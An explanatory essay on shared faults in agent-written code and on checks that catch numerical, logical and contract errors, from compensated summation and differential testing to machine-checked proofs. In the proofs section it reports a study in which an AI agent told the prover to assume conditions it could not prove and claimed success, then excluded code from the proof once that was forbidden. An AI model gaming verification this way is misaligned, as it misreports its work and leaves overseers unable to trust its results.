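An agent that writes a routine often writes its tests as well. These tests can still catch slips, such as a misspelled variable or a reversed comparison. They are less likely to catch a misunderstanding, because the agent may base the expected answer on the same misunderstanding or never think of the case that would expose it. An agent that confuses the two circles could write a test that passes only if the routine reports that three points don't fit inside a circle of radius 8, when they fit inside one of radius 5.

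Knight and Leveson suggest that human testers, too, are likely to make the same mistakes as human programmers. They cite an experiment with eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues provides indirect evidence that language models share mistakes. They graded models' answers against those of another model, the judge. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the judge gets the same 70 right plus ten more. If the two give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20 questions both miss, the judge marks those 12 correct too and gives a score of 82. In the experiment, judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong.

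The rates for quiz questions don't carry over to testing code, because an agent can run the program, work through an example by hand or look up a known result. The results for repeated programs are a closer comparison. When all three programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 27% of the possible gain, which suggests that a model asked twice often makes the same mistake twice. Having a different model write the tests should help, but voting with mixed models still achieved only 44% of the possible gain.

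To avoid this problem, Nogueira and colleagues generated their test inputs with GPT-5-mini, which was not one of the 12 models, and took the expected outputs from programs that people had written.

### Similar libraries and shared faults

Agents also tend to design similar libraries, as Orlanski and colleagues found in 11 of the 15 LibraryDesignBench tasks. For the library that reads typed commands, both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable copied the "builder" style of clap, the established Rust library, in which the programmer adds options one at a time. Neither copied clap's shorter alternative. The researchers judged this by inspecting the libraries with an agent's help, and they compared the libraries' designs, not their faults.

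Similar interfaces are weak evidence of shared faults. An interface determines which routines a caller can use and what information to give them, but most of the calculation happens in the code behind it. Two libraries can both have a routine called "round_to_cents" even if only one rounds correctly. In the 1986 experiment, the specification gave every program the same inputs and outputs, yet six programs never failed and many faults were each found in only one program. Code that looks different can also share a fault, as with the circle mistake, which appeared in three programming languages.

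The convergence suggests that the agents learned from the same libraries and may have absorbed the same assumptions. This matters most for behavior that the interface contract doesn't specify, for example whether a missing value counts as zero. If every agent makes the same choice, a developer who replaces one agent's library with another's will see no change and may conclude that the choice was right.

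Similar interfaces also make the question easier to investigate. Researchers could give the same inputs to libraries by different designers, with little translation code, and count how often two libraries return the same wrong result. They would need correct answers from an independent source, because a production library that the agents imitated could contain the same mistake.

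## Which checks stop an error from passing up the layers?

Comparing two libraries can expose a mistake that only one of them contains. It is less useful against rounding errors, because two correct programs may round differently, and it can't help when both libraries are right and the caller has misread the contract. Each kind of error needs its own checks. Some require only one line of code, while others can take thousands of times a program's normal running time.

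### Keeping the lost digits

Compensated summation reduces the rounding error in a long sum by remembering what each addition lost. The program keeps a running total and a shortfall, which starts at zero. For each new number, it takes four steps:

1. Add the shortfall to the new number.
2. Add the result to the total and round.
3. Subtract the old total from the new one to find how much the total actually rose.
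4. Subtract that rise from the amount in step 1. The difference is the new shortfall.

Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 five times. The correct total is 1,002.

| Addition | 0.4 plus the shortfall | Compensated total | New shortfall | Ordinary total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1,001 | −0.2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1,001 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
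| 4 | 0.6 | 1,002 | −0.4 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,002 | 0 | 1,000 |

The single-precision program that added 0.1 a million times and got 100,958 gets 100,000 with this method.

Compensation turns each addition into four operations, but the slowdown can be small. In *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?*, William Kahan (2006), the main designer of the IEEE 754 standard, timed a program that added tens of millions of terms of a series. Compensation made each pass through the loop only 9% slower. He then ran the program without the shortfall, which an overzealous compiler would delete because it is always zero in exact arithmetic. This version took 17.8 seconds instead of 13.7, because it needed more terms before the total stopped changing, and its answer was wrong from the sixth decimal place.

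*Verificarlo* (Denis, de Oliveira Castro and Petit, 2015) measured the same loss with a real compiler setting, which reduced the accuracy of a sum of 100,000 numbers from 7.3 digits to 5.8. Two other tools missed the change because they worked on the source code, which was still correct. The compiler is a layer too, so a test of numerical accuracy has to use the program as compiled.

Compensated summation corrects only the rounding errors made during addition. If a helper function has already cut half a cent from every amount, even an exact sum of a million amounts will be $5,000 short.

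### Finding rounding errors

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounds outwards so that the exact result always lies between them. If the helper cuts up to a cent from each of a million sales, recorded revenue of $39,995,000 becomes $39,995,000 to $40,005,000. Subtracting costs of $39,900,000 gives a profit between $95,000 and $105,000, which shows that an error of at most 0.025% of revenue can be about 10% of profit.

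Interval arithmetic often gives bounds that are much too wide, because it treats each appearance of a variable as independent. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does 2x − x, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007) describes one remedy, splitting the range and combining the results. Splitting it in half gives −0.5 to 1.5, and more pieces give tighter bounds. The same problem is likely in layered code, where one value can reach the top by several routes. Denis and colleagues consider interval arithmetic practical for particular algorithms but not for a whole scientific program.

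Rerunning a program in higher precision is simpler. The variance that came out as 8 in single precision comes out as 0.667 in double, which exposes the problem. *NSan* (2021) describes a tool that automates this by keeping a more precise copy of every number and comparing the two as the program runs. Doubling the precision was enough to catch most problems.

It matters where the comparison takes place. Kahan discusses a sequence devised by Jean-Michel Muller, which starts with 4 and 4.25 and calculates each later number from the previous two:

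xₙ₊₁ = 108 − (815 − 1500/xₙ₋₁) / xₙ

| Step | Exact value | With 53 binary digits | With 64 binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.988 | 4.988 | 4.988 |
| 15 | 4.999 | 168.939 | 5.028 |
| 20 | 5.000 | 100.000 | 99.904 |
| 80 | 5.000 | 100.000 | 100.000 |

A tester who compares only the final values will see them agree exactly on the wrong answer, even though the values at step 15 clearly disagree. Interval arithmetic gives a result too wide to be useful here unless it carries more than about 344 binary digits, but the width is at least a warning.

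Random rounding requires no extra precision. The tester runs the program many times, rounding each inexact result up or down at random, and looks at how much the answers vary. The estimated number of reliable digits is

−log₁₀(standard deviation / |average|)

If ten runs return answers with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.002, about three digits are reliable. Every run that computes the variance of 10,003, 10,004 and 10,005 returns −8, 0 or 8, so none of the digits is reliable.

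Running a program repeatedly with random rounding measures noise well but can hide a bias, because random rounding removes the bias of ordinary rounding. If a program adds 0.1 a million times with random rounding, the totals average about 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 2. From that spread, a tester would estimate between four and five reliable digits, but the ordinary total of 100,958 has only two. The tester therefore also has to compare the average with the ordinary result. Random rounding also fails on Muller's sequence, where every run converges on the same wrong value, 100.

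Randomized checks can be slow. In Denis and colleagues' test, an ordinary sum of a million numbers took 0.056 seconds, while 128 randomized runs took 835 seconds, or 54 seconds on 16 processor threads. For neural networks, *Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older tool, Verrou, slows each run 10 to 1,000 times. Its replacement was 5 to 60 times faster than Verrou on models with up to 341 million weights. But it had to leave PyTorch's exponential and logarithm functions unperturbed, because random changes there caused large errors. Attention depends on exponentials, so the method doesn't yet cover one of the places where rounding has done the most harm.

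Kahan prefers a test that takes less effort. The program is rerun with every operation rounded down, then with every operation rounded up, and the results are compared. He considers this the most useful test for the effort involved, though not foolproof.

### Finding wrong logic

In differential testing, testers run the same inputs through several independent programs and investigate any disagreement. A random tax amount has a 50% chance of exposing a helper that truncates instead of rounding, so ten amounts will almost certainly expose it if the helper it is compared with doesn't make the same mistake.

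Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used this method on compilers, which almost all other software depends on. They generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. One version of the GCC compiler produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

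Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, although the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs. They suggest that this is because most compiler bugs arise in internal stages that each compiler organizes differently. Two agents that have learned from the same libraries may differ much less than two unrelated compilers do.

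Most of the work in building Csmith went into making it generate programs with only one correct result, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and two correct compilers can disagree about any of them. Two versions of the helper can also disagree when both are correct. If the contract doesn't specify how to round exactly half a cent, a disagreement there comes from a gap in the contract, not a fault in either version.

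A metamorphic test needs only one program. It checks a known relation between outputs, so the tester doesn't have to know the correct output for any input. If a dollar is split in two and each part is rounded to whole cents, the parts should still add up to a dollar. Correct rounding turns $0.649175 and $0.350825 into $0.65 and $0.35, but the faulty helper returns $0.64 and $0.35, losing a cent. Similarly, adding 10,000 to every reading shouldn't change the variance, and shuffling a list of files shouldn't change a chemical shift calculated from them.

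Checking that two outputs of a program are related as expected catches a fault only if the fault breaks that relation. For example, a mirrored set of X-ray data should produce a mirrored protein, and this test would expose a program that ignored the sign of the differences. But it would have missed the fault in the program that Chang's group used, which reversed the sign every time, so mirroring its input would still have mirrored its output. Only data from a protein of known shape could show which of the two mirror images was right.

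A tester can check software that looks for patterns by running it on data with no real effect. Suppose a program compares patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. If the tester assigns the two labels at random and repeats the analysis 1,000 times, a test with a 5% false-positive rate should report an effect about 50 times, give or take 14. A count of 150 would reveal an error even if every competing program had the same one. Eklund's group used resting brain scans this way. A program that never finds anything would also pass, so the tester should plant an effect of known size in some of the data and check that the program finds it.

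### Checking the contract where layers meet

A wrong unit or an unexpected range is easiest to catch when one routine passes a value to another. A program can store the unit with the number, so that a routine that takes newton-seconds rejects a value in pound-force seconds. Without that check, the routine uses a value that is wrong by a factor of 4.45, as happened with the Mars Climate Orbiter.

A range check needs a sensible response when a value is out of range. Ariane 5's navigation unit responded to an oversized number by shutting down. If engineers had written the limit into the contract, they could have compared it with the new rocket's planned flight before launch.

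Error bounds need more care than units, because limiting the error in each call doesn't keep the total error small. Correct rounding can be off by half a cent per amount, and a million such errors could in principle add up to $5,000, the same as the average loss from cutting off fractions of a cent. The contract should specify the direction of the errors as well as their size. For the helper, it could require rounding to the nearest cent, with ties going to the even cent. A test can then check that the average error over many varied amounts is close to zero. The accounting library should also compare its total with an independent figure, such as the bank balance.

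### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every permitted input, while tests cover only a sample. The programmer writes the contract as a mathematical statement, called a specification, and a computer checks a proof that the code satisfies it. Whether this catches an error depends on what the specification requires. If it requires the helper to return a whole number of cents that differs from the original amount by less than one cent, the faulty helper satisfies it, because cutting off the fraction never removes a full cent. If it limits the difference to half a cent, the proof fails. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) points out that a specification can also be too strong and reject a correct program.

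The best evidence of what proof achieves comes from CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program. Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith and found that it sometimes generated wrong code. Six bugs were in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. Two others produced instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof didn't rule these out because it relied on a description of the processor that omitted this limit.

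"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports bugs in the middle stages of every compiler tested except CompCert, whose middle stages are proved correct. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, tests using about six years of processor time found no case where the early 2011 version produced wrong code. Proof worked very well where it applied, and the faults that remained were in unproved code and unstated assumptions.

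### Proofs of agent-written code

Lean (2026), the project behind a language for programs and proofs, reports that a general-purpose AI converted the widely used compression library zlib to that language, passed the library's test suite and proved the code correct. The main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. That requirement is weak by itself, because a "compressor" that changes nothing would satisfy it. The tests and other proofs about the format help exclude such cases.

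kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. A Claude agent ran nearly 106 million tests with damaged and random files in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the library's own code. One of the two bugs it found was in the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had proved anything. The other was in Lean's runtime, the low-level code that every Lean program needs.

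Even the checking software can contain a fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Lean's mathematical definition of one text operation differed from the compiled version. A programmer could use both to "prove" that an empty piece of text was not empty, and from that contradiction prove anything. The flaw was not in the kernel, the small program that checks each step. A user who asked Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen that the proof also relied on the compiler.

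In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proof. The prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, about a tenth of them for one module that a human had written. For most modules, these proofs rule out crashes and memory errors but don't show that the program computes the right results.

Tests against outside references caught two faults that had passed every proof. An encryption routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest key size but wrong for the larger ones. Published test values for the larger sizes exposed the error. In a program for secure connections, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session key. The connection opened normally, but the first encrypted message to OpenSSH, an established program, failed. Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other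 would have missed this fault, because both would have made the same swap.

The agent also tried to avoid the check. When it couldn't prove some conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead. Human review is still necessary because some exclusions are legitimate.

Agents have greatly reduced the work needed to write proofs. Three of Philipp's modules took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. One took six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, but that rests on a single comparison.

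Writing the specification is now the harder part. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real bug reports and feature requests:

| Help the agent received | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A prover, with the agent writing its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the necessary change | 88.2% |
| A prover and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

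An agent that wrote its own specification gained nothing from proving its code. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other AI agents. Most of the rejected ones described some of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that checking code only against a generated specification can miss failures.

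Ma and colleagues also had an agent write extra tests for the patches that had passed without help. In these tests, 134 of the 425 patches, almost a third, behaved differently from the official solution. Some of those differences may concern behaviour that the request left open, so they may not all be mistakes.

People write wrong specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used agents to audit the human-written specifications in a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. They found 80 that were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. On the same problems, the best agent wrote a defensible specification 98.8% of the time, though the agent itself largely judged what was defensible. The difference from the 56% is probably due to the tasks, since a short, self-contained function leaves much less to omit than a change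 to a large project. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is right.

### After the repair

Fixing a library doesn't correct the results it has already produced. If the company fixes the half-cent helper today, last year's ledger will still be $5,000 short, and so will every forecast based on it.

To find the affected results, a company needs a record of how it produced each one. The record should include the input data, the settings, and the version of the program and of every dependency. It should also include the operating system, which affected the results of the chemistry scripts. Suppose the company has 1,000 reports, of which 300 used the faulty version, and 60 of those 300 involved fractions of a cent. With good records, it can rerun those 60 instead of checking all 1,000.

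It helps to rerun the old version first. If it reproduces the old result, any change under the new version comes from the repair; otherwise, something else has changed too. The reruns should start at the lowest affected layer and move up, and they can stop wherever a recalculated value matches the old one exactly. Rerunning requires the original data, which most of the brain-imaging groups had not archived. Recalculation also can't undo some harm, such as the infections that followed the delay in England's contact tracing.

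Repairing a fault is riskier when other code relies on it, as the accounting library does through its half-cent correction. The programmer who adds such a correction can attach a test that passes only while the fault exists, such as a check that the helper still turns $1.649175 into $1.64. When someone repairs the helper, the test fails and leads them to the correction.

If the library's author doesn't know all the callers, publishing the corrected routine under a new name and letting each program switch once its developers have checked it is safer. But each program must switch completely, or it may mix old and corrected values as the Patriot's software did. Finding programs that contain their own copy of the faulty code requires a separate search.

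### Matching checks to the earlier cases

Easy checks would probably have exposed most of the failures in earlier sections. "Judgement" marks cases where no one is known to have tried the check.

| Case | Cheapest check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver index | Recalculate it from share prices once a month | Judgement |
| Patriot clock | Convert a count of 100 hours with both routines and compare | Judgement |
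| Flash attention | Repeat the failed training run with the attention output in 32 bits | Tested: training was stable |
| Average of averages in training | Split one batch into unequal parts and check that the gradient stays the same | Judgement |
| Softmax kernel | Check that each row adds up to 1 | Judgement |
| Mirrored proteins | Process data from a known protein and look at the twist of its helices | Partly tested: Jeffrey could see the twist at 3.8 ångströms or finer |
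| AFNI's grid edges | Compare its false-positive rate with other packages' on resting scans | Tested: this led to the fault |
| Gaussian noise assumption | Count false positives on resting scans | Tested |
| Missing rows in the debt spreadsheet | Count the countries in the average | Judgement |
| Gene names turned into dates | Search the gene column for dates | Tested: scans found thousands of affected papers |
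| Missing COVID-19 cases | Compare the number of rows sent and received | Judgement |
| Ariane 5 | Run the navigation software on the new rocket's planned flight path | Judgement |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Store the unit with each value and reject a mismatch | Judgement |
| Chemistry scripts | Shuffle the list of files and rerun | Judgement |
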